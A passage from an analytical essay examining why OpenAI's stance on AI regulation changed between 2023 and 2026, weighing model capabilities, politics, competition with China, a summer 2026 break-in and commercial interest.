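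Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool, but that a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss. His reply strengthens the case for government testers, though he did not present it that way. A tester who tries to make the finished model break into a network measures the effects of every stage of training. Combining the results of many such tests into one agreed number is much harder.

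### More capable models

Lehane says OpenAI took its 2026 positions because AI improved quickly. He gave this explanation for the California endorsements in September and again in November, when he told VandeHei and Allen that the company's priorities and urgency were a response to "the rapidly advancing capabilities".

OpenAI's test results fit this account. In June, the company placed GPT-5.6 below its "Critical" level for hacking. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On September 9, Lehane called for mandatory national rules.

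Better models do not explain Altman's earlier move away from licensing, between May 2023 and May 2025. AI improved a great deal in those years, but he had proposed a licence for models more powerful than those of 2023, so his case for one became stronger as OpenAI approached the danger he had described. At the 2025 hearing, he explained the change by saying he had become more worried about rules going too far. He did not say that AI had turned out to be less dangerous than he expected.

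### A new administration and a harsher Washington

OpenAI's language in 2025 is consistent with the change of president that January. The administration wanted fewer rules, and OpenAI's submission in March began by quoting Trump. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TechCrunch that Lehane's arguments in November 2026 marked a noticeable shift from OpenAI's earlier focus on faster development, fewer regulatory barriers and more infrastructure (reported in Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США*). But OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 five months before Trump took office, so the new administration cannot have started the company's retreat from binding rules.

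The timing in late 2026 is also consistent with a political motive. VandeHei and Allen expected Washington to be harsher on AI companies after the midterms, and OpenAI scheduled its campaign to start right after the vote. Lehane said that a company could "chase the moment" or try to inform it with ideas, and he also wanted to influence the 2028 presidential candidates. This is good evidence that the election shaped when and how OpenAI presented its proposals, but weaker evidence that it shaped their content. Lehane had called for mandatory rules two months before the vote, and the company had proposed mandatory testing in June, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress.

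### Competition with China

China has been part of OpenAI's case throughout. At the 2025 hearing, Altman was answering a question about the AI race when he called required approval disastrous. In July 2026, days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Lehane said the model showed why the United States needed a coherent national standard, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). He wanted a process that would get leading American models to cybersecurity specialists at home and in allied countries. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argued that a national system could provide both safety and innovation, and warned of confusion about which models companies could deploy, when and to whom.

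OpenAI cited the same rivalry to argue first against government involvement and later for some of it, so the rivalry alone cannot explain why its position changed. The rivalry is more consistent with the part of OpenAI's position that stayed the same. From 2025 onward, the company supported rules that let a developer plan a launch and opposed rules that could delay one indefinitely.

### The events of the summer

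The government's interventions in June gave OpenAI a practical reason to want written rules. By July, OpenAI had taken GPT-5.6 through a federal process that was still undefined. Lehane wrote that month that developers were submitting models for tests before the federal framework was complete, and that the labs had learned they needed a "consistent and repeatable approach". He added that neither an "undefined federal process" nor differing state laws would produce a coherent system.

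The July break-in had a clearer effect on OpenAI's policy. In September, Lehane called for notice of break-ins, which would have covered almost exactly what had happened to Hugging Face. He also named monitoring as the most urgent subject for industry standards and wrote that OpenAI was developing a framework for reporting serious misalignment incidents. OpenAI published its blueprint before any of these events, so they do not explain the mandatory testing in it.

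### Commercial interest

OpenAI benefits from most of what it has proposed. In 2023 it wanted licences only for models more powerful than those it was selling. Since 2025 it has opposed the rule most likely to delay its launches. The Next Web wrote in September that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind of regulation. Brennan called Lehane's November essay the work of a private company defending policies for its own benefit.

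The company's political spending has raised the same suspicion. OpenAI wrote on June 1, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), that no single company or organisation should shape the future of AI. Brockman helps fund a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that wants federal law to override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts that with Lehane's praise for state legislation. The two efforts can be consistent, because OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws eventually. They conflict if the super PAC succeeds before Congress passes the federal rules that OpenAI calls a condition for overriding those laws.

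Some of OpenAI's later proposals could cost it money. Audits can produce embarrassing findings, a safety case can delay a training run, and a limit on what its models can do would restrict the product that investors are paying for. This is evidence against the view that the company only asks for what is convenient. The evidence is weaker where rivals would face the same burdens, or where OpenAI itself would decide whether it had to stop.

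Commercial interest also explains what stayed the same in OpenAI's position better than what changed. OpenAI had customers and competitors both in 2023, when it asked for a licensing agency, and in 2025, when Altman called required approval disastrous. By 2026 it had more to lose from a delay because GPT-5.6 was awaiting release and a share sale was being prepared, but OpenAI has not given that as a reason for its position in any document or statement.
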